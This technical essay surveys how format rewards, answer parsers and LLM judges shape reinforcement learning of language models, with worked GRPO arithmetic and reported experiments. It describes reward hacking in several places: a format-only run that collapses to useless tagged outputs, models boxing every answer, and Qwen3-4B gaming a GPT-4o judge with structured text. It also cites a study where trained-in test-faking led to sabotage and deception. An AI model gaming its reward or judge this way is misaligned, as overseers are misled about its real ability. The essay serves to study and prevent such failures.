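Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse the same conflict for rewards with three levels: $\alpha$ for a correct answer, $\beta$ for a wrong answer in the right format and $\gamma$ for everything else. In their setup a correct answer must also be well formatted, so the reward is a constant plus $\beta - \gamma$ for good format plus a further $\alpha - \beta$ for correctness. Maximising the average reward then pulls the model's reasoning in two directions. One pull is towards reasoning that tends to end in correct answers, the other towards reasoning that tends to end in well-formatted ones, with weights

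$$(\alpha - \beta)\,P(\text{correct}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\beta - \gamma)\,P(\text{format})$$

Consider a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time and formats its answer correctly 90% of the time, correctness gets a weight of 0.009 and format gets 0.09. Format has ten times the weight, even though it adds only 0.1 to the reward and correctness adds another 0.9. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model will tend to hack the reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format.

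The weights alone overstate the danger late in training, however. When nearly every attempt is well formatted, the format term pulls the policy towards what it already does. A simplified policy with two adjustable logits makes this visible. One logit sets the probability $f$ that an output is well formatted, and the other sets the probability $c$ that a well-formatted answer is right. The average reward is $f(0.1 + 0.9c)$, and its gradient with respect to the two logits is

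$$f(1-f)(0.1 + 0.9c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\,f\,c(1-c)$$

For $c = 0.01$, the gradients are as follows.

| Well-formatted share $f$ | Push on format | Push on accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0262 | 0.0036 | 7.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.0098 | 0.0080 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.0088 | 0.12 |

The format reward dominates only while the model is still learning the format. If accuracy hasn't collapsed once the model has learned it, training can start to improve accuracy. But if the model has also learned to give short answers without reasoning, $c$ may have fallen so far that the correctness reward has nothing to reinforce. This calculation uses the plain average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which strengthens the push toward the format in groups where every answer is wrong, as in the example above.

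Making $\beta$ negative, so that a well-formatted wrong answer loses points, does not by itself remove the reward for format. Zhou and colleagues point out that only the differences $\alpha - \beta$ and $\beta - \gamma$ matter. If a wrong answer scores −0.5 with the right format and −1 without it, the right format still adds 0.5.

They propose dividing each part of the reward by how often the policy earns it:

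$$r = \frac{\alpha - \beta}{P(\text{correct})}\,[\text{correct}] + \frac{\beta - \gamma}{P(\text{format})}\,[\text{well formatted}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The two pulls then have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on every prompt, however hard. In practice the trainer has to estimate both probabilities from the sampled attempts. When none of them is correct, there is nothing to enlarge, and the format points are again the only signal.

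Dropping the middle reward level is simpler if the model no longer needs it. *Binary Beats Tiered*, a personal project with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, began with supervised fine-tuning and then compared an all-or-nothing reward with a tiered one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, and the all-or-nothing reward did better.

### Training on format alone

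A researcher posted a small controlled test of these effects in June 2026. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, 100 training problems from GSM8K and groups of eight attempts. The prompt asked the model to solve the problem step by step and put its final answer in answer tags. The three runs differed only in the reward. One rewarded the tags, one rewarded accuracy, and one weighted accuracy at 0.7 and the tags at 0.3.

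| Reward | Well formatted, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy, 0.3 format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The accuracy in the table counts only the last number in the output as the answer, but the accuracy reward accepted the right number anywhere in the text.

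In the format-only run, the model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. Most of the loss came from the updates that taught the format. By the first evaluation, at step 20, accuracy had already dropped to 0.060, and format compliance had only just reached 0.968. The researcher's explanation, that no reward signal was left to maintain accuracy once every attempt earned full format points, accounts only for accuracy failing to recover after that drop.

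Those updates did more than favour the well-formatted attempts the model was already writing. In a related run, the same untrained model used the tags in 41.7% of attempts and put the right answer inside them in 10.0% of all attempts, so about 24% of its well-formatted attempts were correct. Its overall accuracy was also about 24%. If training had only made all well-formatted attempts more common by the same proportion, accuracy would have stayed near that level.

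The policy instead moved towards one kind of well-formatted output that was nearly always wrong. These outputs were probably short, because the test capped outputs at 512 tokens and an attempt that reasoned at length risked being cut off before it closed its tags. The prompt also showed the tags around an example answer, 42, and a model that copied this example for every problem would have earned a perfect reward.

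The researcher had expected the easier part of the mixed reward to crowd out the harder one, but both scores rose. This may be because the correctness reward provided a signal in almost every group. The untrained model was right 37.7% of the time by the looser check that supplied the reward, and by the earlier arithmetic, about 98% of groups of eight would then contain both right and wrong answers. The run therefore didn't test problems the model can hardly ever solve, where crowding out is most likely.

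The mixed reward's curve would still have misled anyone who watched only that curve. The reward rose from 0.381 to 0.570, and about 70% of that increase (0.134) came from format compliance, which rose by 0.448 and had a weight of 0.3. During the first 20 steps, the mixed reward rose while accuracy fell slightly under both ways of counting it.

### What a single seed can show

All three runs used one random seed, and each score came from 50 test problems, apparently sampled eight times each. The untrained model scored 0.228 in one run and 0.258 in the other two, apparently because the hardware differed, which gives some idea of the noise.

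A fall from 0.228 to 0.025 is much larger than that. This one run shows that format training can do harm, though not how often the collapse happens or whether a larger model would suffer it. The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence, because the mixed run gained 0.067 and the accuracy-only run 0.077, and a second seed could easily reverse their order. Adding a correctness reward prevented the collapse once here, so it is also unclear whether it does so reliably.

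Training can also affect a property that earns no reward, and the effect varies between models. When only accuracy earned points, the 0.5-billion-parameter model nearly stopped using the tags. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained the same way, used them more often, with compliance rising from 0.230 to 0.398.

In the format-only run, reinforcement made some outputs more common, and those outputs happened to be useless. This is not evidence that the model decided to cheat, because nobody had told it about a loophole, and nothing suggests that it represented the scoring rule or understood that the researcher wanted correct answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, first gave models knowledge of specific tricks for faking a passed test, such as ending the program early with a success code, and then rewarded passing tests. Those models learned to use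 the tricks and also showed wider misbehaviour, including sabotage and deception. The format-only run shows that a badly designed reward can produce hacking without that knowledge. It does not show whether such hacking leads to sabotage, and it gives no reason to think that a more capable model would hack with as little understanding.

### Format rewards that raised accuracy

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The format reward gave 1 to any response that contained a LaTeX box for the final answer, whatever the box contained. The table gives the gains on the MATH-500 test in percentage points.

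| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 of the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with half of all attempts rewarded | 21.4 |
| A box, whatever its contents | 13.8 |

The format reward produced the smallest gain of the six, but still almost half the gain from rewarding correct answers. The size of the format gain is less certain than the table suggests, because co-author Nathan Lambert reported gains of 19.8 points for format and 24.6 for correct answers in an early account on Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

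These results did not hold for every model. For OLMo2-7B, only correct-answer rewards produced gains. Shao and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning from Qwen models alone.

The proposed explanation is that training brought out something Qwen2.5-Math could already do. The model often reasons by writing Python code, without running it, and does better when it reasons this way. Even under spurious rewards, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%.

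For random rewards, the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to GRPO's clipping. If clipping limits the change in a token's probability to 20% in either direction, a token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, and a lower limit of 0.68, so clipping restrains only decreases. A token with probability 0.02 has limits of 0.024 and 0.016, and clipping restrains it about equally in both directions. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so over many updates the uneven limits favour whatever the model already does most. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the outputs are, without the model learning anything from the rewards.

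Another possible explanation is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to the presence of benchmark problems in Qwen2.5's training data. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. Its tests treat any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as contaminated. This assumes part of what the paper set out to explain, since the model could also have learned to solve some of those questions.

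Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper, lists the gain from the format reward as 16.4 points and then adjusts it to about zero. An adjustment that large would make sense if the original baseline was too low. Prompt format alone can change these models' scores a lot, as Liu and colleagues found when they added instructions about tags. If an untrained model often fails to put its answer in the box and the grader checks only there, a format reward raises the score without improving the model's mathematics.

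### Why both results can hold

The two experiments are easier to reconcile by asking how often the untrained model's well-formatted attempts are correct. If format training only made well-formatted outputs more common and the others rarer, accuracy would move towards

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{well formatted}) = \frac{P(\text{correct and well formatted})}{P(\text{well formatted})}$$

A model that boxes 60% of its answers, and gets 70% of the boxed ones right but only 20% of the rest, has 50% accuracy and would reach 70% by boxing everything. Qwen2.5-Math could easily fit this pattern, because a boxed answer in mathematical text usually comes at the end of a complete worked solution. Rewarding the box then also rewards the solution before it. Answer tags don't have this association with worked solutions, and in the 0.5-billion-parameter model they had almost no connection with being right.

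The formula only gives a starting point, as that model's collapse well below 24% shows. But it allows a quick check before training, because the few hundred attempts sampled to measure the starting success rate also show whether well-formatted attempts are more accurate. If they aren't, format points have no obvious way to improve accuracy and could reduce it in several ways.

### When the format is the goal

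Sometimes the model gets the output format wrong. *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON with fields for ingredients, steps and nutrition. The reward gives 1 point for valid JSON, 1 for including every required key and up to 0.4 for code-block formatting. Content earns up to 0.5 for word overlap with a reference recipe, and there is a tiny penalty for unusual length. By these formulas, a perfectly formatted recipe with useless content earns 2.4 of a possible 2.9 points.

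| Training | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0% |
| All reward parts | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without points for valid JSON | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without points for required keys | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |

Content didn't get worse even with that lopsided reward. The supervised model already wrote reasonable recipes but mostly failed to format them correctly, so format was the right thing to train.

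The rows with a part missing show that each rule has little effect beyond what it checks. Without points for required keys, the model learned to produce valid JSON that left out fields such as the cooking steps, and more than half of its records failed the structural check. Content accuracy, a blend of word overlap and a GPT-4 rating, did not fall, so neither it nor the validity score reflected that most records were unusable. The row above shows the opposite failure. Structural accuracy is higher than validity there, presumably because the key check only looks for the key names in the text, so a record with a missing bracket can pass.

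Hu and Wu report that the model learned syntax in the first 100 steps and improved its content more gradually over the next 150, the same order as in the two-logit example. They attribute this order to larger gradients from the structural rewards, but they didn't measure those gradients. They also cite Ng and colleagues' work on potential-based shaping to support adding structural points, but its guarantee doesn't cover points awarded to finished outputs, as the section on partial credit showed. The paper also reports a PPO baseline trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but later lists PPO with LoRA among the baselines it lacks.

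Much smaller models can learn this kind of task too. Liquid AI's *IFStruct* benchmark, released in June 2026, tests whether a model can write a few invented items, such as two recipes, in JSON or YAML (another text format for named fields). An output passes only if every field name, type, number range and item count is as requested. The company's 350-million-parameter model passed 21.1% of the test before GRPO and 44.9% after.

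Liquid AI notes that this beats Qwen3.5-4B, at 36.25%. That comparison is fragile because, in an attempt to reproduce the larger model's score, the same model scored 86.0%, 61.5% and 16.0% depending only on the settings that separate its thinking from its response. The small model's improvement is more convincing, partly because it extended to other tests. Its score on the Structured Output Benchmark, which also checks the values a model extracts from text, rose from 56.1 to 68.0, although it gained only about two points on a third benchmark.

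Monigatti, Burtenshaw and Paniego at Hugging Face trained the same 350-million-parameter model on a free GPU, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Content Deep Dive*. They ran 100 steps on about 500 examples and updated about 6 million parameters. The rewards covered valid formatting, the number of fields and compliance with a JSON schema, which is a formal description of the expected record. The IFStruct pass rate rose from 22.6% to 29.7%. Nearly all of the gain was in JSON, where the rate rose from 18.0% to 31.9%, while YAML hardly changed. The model apparently learned to write better JSON without becoming much better at following a requested structure in general.

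### Valid records with the wrong contents

The IFStruct checker tests whether each value has the right type and falls within the allowed range or list of options, but not whether it is correct or makes sense. It doesn't enforce a minimum text length, so a recipe with an empty string in every free-text field could pass. Liquid AI says anyone who trains on the benchmark should add a separate signal for quality, such as a language model as a judge. The format reward for the calendar record has the same gap, because it gives full reward for five field names with nothing in them.

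If empty records become more common during training, the policy has learned an easy output that passes the check, and the reward needs to change. A complete record with a wrong value, such as a duration of 180 minutes, is harder to interpret, because the model may have been making that mistake all along. Hu and Wu checked a sample of failures by hand and found that most of those after training were valid JSON with wrong values. That alone doesn't show that the reward caused the errors, because when a model stops making syntax errors, wrong values make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if they are no more frequent than before.

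Measuring accuracy among valid records before and after training helps distinguish these cases. In Ray's tests of small models, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 12.0% were usable, meaning both valid and correct, so about one valid record in five was correct. If format training made every output valid and kept that proportion, 19.5% would be usable. If the usable share stayed at 12.0%, the extra valid records would not have increased the number of usable ones. Constrained decoding did slightly worse, at 11.0%.

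## Strict format checks that reject correct answers

A strict format check gives no reward to a correct answer that lacks the required tags. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in 30% of its attempts and uses the tags in 20%, independently. A check that requires both rewards only 6% of attempts, so four out of five correct answers earn 0. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that at least one earns a reward is 39%, compared with 94% if correctness alone were required.

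Most groups that still have a rewarded attempt have exactly one. On average, about two of the other seven attempts are also correct but untagged. The rewarded attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rest get −0.38, so the update makes those correct solutions less likely.

The damage is worse if the model uses the tags more often with one way of answering. For example, the same model might work step by step in three quarters of its attempts and answer immediately in the rest.

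| Way of answering | Share of attempts | Right | Tagged | Right and tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 75% | 36% | 8% | 2.9% |
| At once | 25% | 12% | 56% | 6.7% |

Overall, 30% of answers are still right and 20% are still tagged. Quick answers are right a third as often, but they earn more than twice the average reward, so training favours them at first. The best policy is still to work step by step and add the tags, but by the time the model uses the tags reliably, it may have mostly stopped working step by step.

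### Penalising bad format

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher rule in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which used GRPO to train ten base models that had no instruction tuning on school and competition mathematics. The standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no points for format. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a reward of −1 for any response that broke a format rule, such as the requirement to put the final answer in a LaTeX box.

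Under the penalty, Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. With the standard reward, Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% and Qwen's from 40.3% to 55.2%. Zeng and colleagues present the penalty's effect as training curves, which show its direction more clearly than its size.

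The scoring rule explains why Llama's accuracy didn't improve. It gives 1 for a boxed right answer and −1 for any unboxed answer, even a right one. If a boxed wrong answer still earns 0, the rule is equivalent to giving full credit for a boxed right answer, half credit for a boxed wrong answer and none for an unboxed answer, because adding 1 to every reward and halving the result leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

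The table shows the advantages in a group with one formatted wrong answer, two unformatted right ones and five unformatted wrong ones.

| Attempts | Correctness alone | Strict check, no penalty | Penalty of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong, formatted | −0.58 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 2 right, unformatted | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 5 wrong, unformatted | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

Under the strict check without a penalty, the model learns nothing from this group. Adding the penalty does harm, because the only attempt that becomes more likely is wrong. At the rates in the opening example, this happens in the 44% of groups that contain formatted wrong answers and no formatted right ones.

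The scoring rule doesn't explain why Llama's responses grew longer, since a longer response doesn't make it easier to put the answer in a box. Zeng and colleagues say that the model optimised too heavily for the format and failed to learn how to answer. In their main experiments, under 5% of responses hit the length limit for most models, but Mistral-7B-v0.1 hit it much more often, and its long responses turned out to be incoherent text in several languages. The same figure for the penalised Llama run would help to show whether the extra length was reasoning or a failure to stop.

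Qwen's decline is harder to explain, because Qwen nearly always follows the format and so rarely incurs the penalty. The penalty may have mostly hit long attempts that ran out of space before reaching the box. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, three are wrong and one is cut off. If the reward depends only on correctness, the cut-off attempt gets an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong answers. With the penalty, it gets −1.98 and the wrong answers get −0.54, so the update discourages long reasoning most. That would fit the shorter reasoning, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

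Some rewards rank a tagged wrong answer above an untagged right one without an explicit rule to do so. The reward in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) gives up to 5 points for tags and up to 3 for the answer, and deducts points for missing tags and for answers the parser can't find. A fully tagged right answer earns 8 points, a fully tagged wrong one usually earns 3.5, and a right answer with no tags earns −6.5. Not all of the paper's runs collapsed, and the better ones reached about 65% on GSM8K. The runs started from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which probably had less trouble with tags than a base model would.

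### Getting the format from the prompt

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters without a format reward. The scoring program gives 1 if the text between the answer tags matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

This is still a strict format check, because a correct answer without tags earns 0. But unlike the −1 penalty, it never gives a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one, and it gives no points for tags around a wrong answer.

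The models learned the format mostly from the prompt, which describes the tags, shows where the answer goes, states that a program will extract it, and ends by opening the reasoning tag. Hu and colleagues were surprised to find that even the base models produced well-formatted responses with high probability when given this prompt. The share of well-formatted responses rose quickly early in training, because correct answers earned a reward only inside the tags, so reinforcing correct answers also reinforced using the tags.

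In the opening example, suppose a better prompt raises the share of tagged attempts from 20% to 90% and leaves accuracy at 30%. The strict check then rewards 27% of attempts instead of 6%, and 92% of groups of eight contain at least one rewarded attempt. The harm from a strict check therefore depends mostly on how often the model uses the format before training.

Other conditions also helped Hu and colleagues. They sampled 64 attempts per prompt, so even at a 6% success rate, 98% of groups would contain at least one success. They trained with PPO, which can learn from a group even when all its attempts succeed or all fail. They also excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their checker couldn't score reliably, and problems that were almost always or never solved. Anyone training with groups of four and a model that often omits its tags shouldn't expect the same result.

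Instructions about tags can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 38.2% to 0.0% for one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier. Zeng and colleagues found that complex prompts often made training unstable for models that were poor at following instructions, so they gave Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen models simpler ones. Both the share of tagged responses and the accuracy are therefore worth measuring under each candidate prompt before training, because a prompt that improves one can reduce the other.

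### A penalty on exploration in a grid game

A result from outside language models shows how a small penalty can stop learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents in MysteryPath, a grid game where the agent has to follow an invisible path to a goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so it can learn from its mistakes within an episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

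In one version, each step off the path also carries a penalty of 1/128. Agents can avoid this penalty, and according to Malegaonkar and colleagues' analysis, it doesn't change the best policy. The six network designs they tested succeeded in 6% to 20% of episodes without the penalty and in 0% with it, averaged over ten runs each. By the end of training, the agents with the penalty stayed on squares they had already found to be safe until they reached the 128-step limit.

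An agent that succeeds in 15% of episodes and steps off the path 20 times per episode earns roughly 0.15 per episode and loses roughly 0.16 in penalties. At that stage, it does better by staying put than by exploring, but then it never learns the path.

A bonus for visiting new places fixed the problem for the five designs with memory. One such bonus worked even though it was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty for a misstep, so it didn't need to cancel the penalty. A similar penalty caused no collapse in a second game, which has no place to wait without being penalized.

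Under a −1 format penalty, a formatted wrong answer plays a similar role to the safe square. The comparison is loose, because a language model can try different reasoning inside the tags without any added penalty, while the MysteryPath agent can't explore without risking a fall. It applies best to a model that can't yet reason well and follow the format in the same attempt.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried a tiny reward for re-entering familiar squares, again too small to change the best policy. The success rate of the designs with memory fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. The reward resembles a format bonus on hard prompts, where easy points unrelated to the task can dominate the early updates.

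### The parser as part of the reward

Even a reward with no format rule depends on format, because the checker can only credit answers that its parser finds and recognises. Two measures of the checker's performance are precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 but an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

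A checker with a recall of 0.9 can still harm training because its errors aren't spread evenly across prompts. *Checking the Checkers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight attempts at the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. When a checker rejects every correct attempt in a group, the rewards are the same as for a prompt the model can't solve.

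*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) traces this kind of clustering to a single formatting pattern in each model, not a gap in reasoning ability. Its exact-match checker never accepted a wrong answer from any of three models, but it rejected correct ones at rates that depended heavily on the language. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests an extreme version, a checker that gives 0 to every response in English, which leaves almost no learning signal at the start of training.

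The researcher who trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on format alone also compared three parsers on 500 of the model's outputs to school math problems. One accepts an output if the right number appears anywhere in it, another reads the last number, and the strictest reads only the number inside the answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, identified the answer each output gave. Its labels matched the researcher's on 48 of 50 outputs, and the researcher had mislabeled the other two.

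| Parser | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 5 | 57 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 12 | 5 |
| Number inside the tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 96 | 2 |

Of the 500 outputs, 140 (28%) were correct, but the tag parser rejected 96 of those and accepted only 9% of all outputs. If every prompt were equally hard, 93% of groups of eight outputs would contain a correct answer, but only 52% would contain one that this parser accepts.

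### An accurate parser can still be a poor reward

The last-number parser was clearly the most accurate. To test whether it was also the best choice for training, the researcher trained the model once with each parser supplying the reward. Each trained model then answered 50 test problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. The second column of scores is for answers sampled randomly, as in training, and graded by the last-number parser.

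| Parser supplying the reward | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Number inside the tags | 0.480 | 0.282 |

Under greedy decoding, the model trained with the most accurate parser scored lowest. The gap between 0.320 and 0.460 is seven problems out of 50, or about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, and each run used a single random seed. With sampled outputs, the model trained with the most accurate parser did better than the untrained one, and the model rewarded through the tags gained the least.

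The researcher read the outputs and found mostly small arithmetic errors and no sign of broken formatting. One explanation is that GRPO trains on sampled outputs, so it can raise average accuracy without improving the single most probable answer. The experiment is far too small to show that accurate parsers make bad rewards, but it is a reason to test a parser as a reward instead of assuming that its accuracy is enough.

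In the run with the tag parser, that parser's score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but the share of outputs with tags also rose, from 0.417 to 0.890. If accuracy among tagged outputs had stayed at 24%, more tagging alone would have raised the score to 0.213, accounting for two thirds of the gain. The score from the last-number parser, which doesn't need tags, rose by less than two percentage points.

In that run, the model also learned to use the tags without a separate format reward, much as in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Its accuracy did not collapse, whereas it had when only the tags earned points.

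### The case for strict extraction

Verma recommends strict parsing for training as well as evaluation, after a warm-up that teaches the model to put its answer in a box. The parser should read only the box and give no credit unless the response contains exactly one. It should then compare values instead of text, so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

The advice came partly from a misleading evaluation. Verma had tested a trained Qwen3 model with a limit of 512 tokens, and the model often used them all on reasoning before giving a boxed answer. The parser then took a number from the middle of the reasoning instead, which made the model look broken. With a longer limit, the separate thinking mode off and only boxed answers counted, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%. This is a difference of two problems out of 200, so the training had made no measurable difference.

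Verma also argues that if a parser guesses which text is the answer, a policy can exploit it by producing text that looks like one. The parser audit supports this concern, since the parser that accepts the right number anywhere was wrong about 57 of the 192 outputs it accepted. A policy could get more reward from that parser by listing extra numbers, and requiring exactly one box prevents this.

The two sets of results on the last-number rule seem to conflict because they come from different kinds of output. The rule works well on short solutions that end with the answer, and badly on solutions that stop halfway. Strict extraction rejects few correct answers when the model nearly always uses the box, but many when it doesn't, as happened with the 96 rejected answers. Verma's recommendation therefore depends on the warm-up. However, a warm-up can limit what reinforcement learning later achieves,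 as Zeng and colleagues found when they first fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on short solutions.

A length limit can also act as a strict format check. In Verma's first run on the Countdown puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced this to about 3% of responses, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. Truncation is therefore one of the first things to check when a reward stays at zero.

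### Test scores that depend on the answer marker

The same parsing errors can also make a capable model appear to fail an evaluation. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of tasks with several kinds of reward. Three of the resulting models, each trained with a different learned reward model, scored 0.00% on GSM8K, down from 31.99% before training. But on the harder Hendrycks-MATH test, their scores rose from 19.8% to 35.8%, 67.0% and 72.6%.

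The instructions required four hash signs before a GSM8K answer and a box around a Hendrycks-MATH answer, but the models boxed both. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, and the models did stop following an instruction that the reward models didn't enforce. However, a GSM8K score of 0.00% doesn't show whether the trained models could still do school arithmetic.

The untrained model's score of 31.99% probably has the same problem. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the older Qwen-2.5-7B scored 88.2% on GSM8K without any reinforcement learning. When Feng and colleagues used a simple rule that compared the final number with the reference, Qwen3-8B rose to 95.30%. Much of the apparent 63-point gain may have come from learning to write the hash signs.

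Parsing can also change which reward appears to work best. Ahmadi and colleagues had a language model write 50 reward functions, then trained models on various combinations of them. They scored the trained models once by reading only the solution tags and once with a flexible parser that looks for a number elsewhere if the tags fail.

| Added reward functions | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
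|---|---|---|
| Five, one from each round of the search | 0.660 | 0.673 |
| The five best | 0.651 | 0.672 |
| The three best | 0.585 | 0.677 |

With strict parsing, the three-reward model scored significantly worse than the models trained with larger reward combinations (p < 10⁻⁶). With flexible parsing, the gap disappeared. The significance test had detected a real difference in tagging. About 120 of the model's 1,319 test answers were correct but not tagged as the strict parser required.

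Flexible parsers can record an answer that the model never gave. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a fallback rule took the last "true" or "false" in a response as the model's verdict, even when the response had run out of space mid-reasoning. This affected the untrained model almost exclusively, because the trained models had learned to state a verdict in the expected form. The paper reports both strict and permissive scores. To make the strict parser fair, its developers read the responses that a narrow pattern had missed and added the phrasings the models used. Every response still marked as having no verdict was unfinished.

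### Formatting that fooled a judge

A language model judge avoids many parsing errors because it can recognise a right answer in almost any form, but formatting may also affect its judgement. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case among 16 training runs. Qwen3-4B was trained on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o comparing each answer to the reference. Around step 400, Qwen3-4B's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a test not used in training, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

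Su then checked 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% of the untrained model's responses. The model had learned to write longer responses with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled as key context, but it had not become more knowledgeable. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% is so much lower than the judged score on the training curve.

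Random error in the judge doesn't explain the result, since five repeat gradings of the same responses averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Su also had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's responses without changing their answers, and judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that the judge generally scores structured text higher, if the reformatting did leave the answers unchanged. Checking the reformatted responses for the reference answer would have ruled out accidental corrections.

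The team replaced the judge's long prompt, full of examples and special cases, with a five-line question asking whether the two answers mean the same thing. They haven't seen the problem since. The simpler prompt may have fixed it, but only one of the original 16 runs had shown the behaviour, so its absence is limited evidence. They also use the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a new weakness in it could raise both scores. The search for the reference answer exposed the original problem because it was a separate check from the judge.

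### Separate checks for training and evaluation

How strictly a training check should enforce a format rule depends on which program requires it. In the calendar example, the calendar program requires valid JSON with the right field names and cannot use a record without its closing brace. Only the scoring program requires the tags around the record. While the model still often omits the tags, the training parser can accept a complete record outside them, as long as there is only one. It should give no credit to an unfinished response or one that contains several different records. It should also never score a right answer below a wrong one because of the tags.

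Once the model uses the tags in about 90% of attempts, a strict parser rejects few correct answers and leaves less room for guessing. If the model still often omits the tags after a change of prompt, it is better to teach the format first than to penalise missing tags.

Evaluation needs at least two scores: the share of outputs that contain the right answer anywhere, and the share that the receiving program can use. In Ray's tests of small models, these were 19.7% and 12.0%. Better formatting alone could raise the second score to the level of the first. The untrained and trained models should have the same evaluation script, length limit and decoding settings.

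The evaluation code should not reuse the training reward, because it would repeat the reward's mistakes. This is why the run with the tag parser appeared to nearly triple its accuracy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. The training record contains prompts, outputs and the checker's verdicts, and it would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, so analyzing it cannot reveal wrong answers that the checker accepts. Their proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but the argument also applies to checkers that do, since the record shows a rejected answer as 0 whether it was right or wrong.

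Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers compared a random quarter of the accepted answers with the true answers and used the results to correct the training updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

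Few projects can feed audits back into training like this, but reading a small random sample of outputs takes little effort. The sample should include both accepted and rejected outputs, because reading only the accepted ones would miss every correct answer that the parser rejected.

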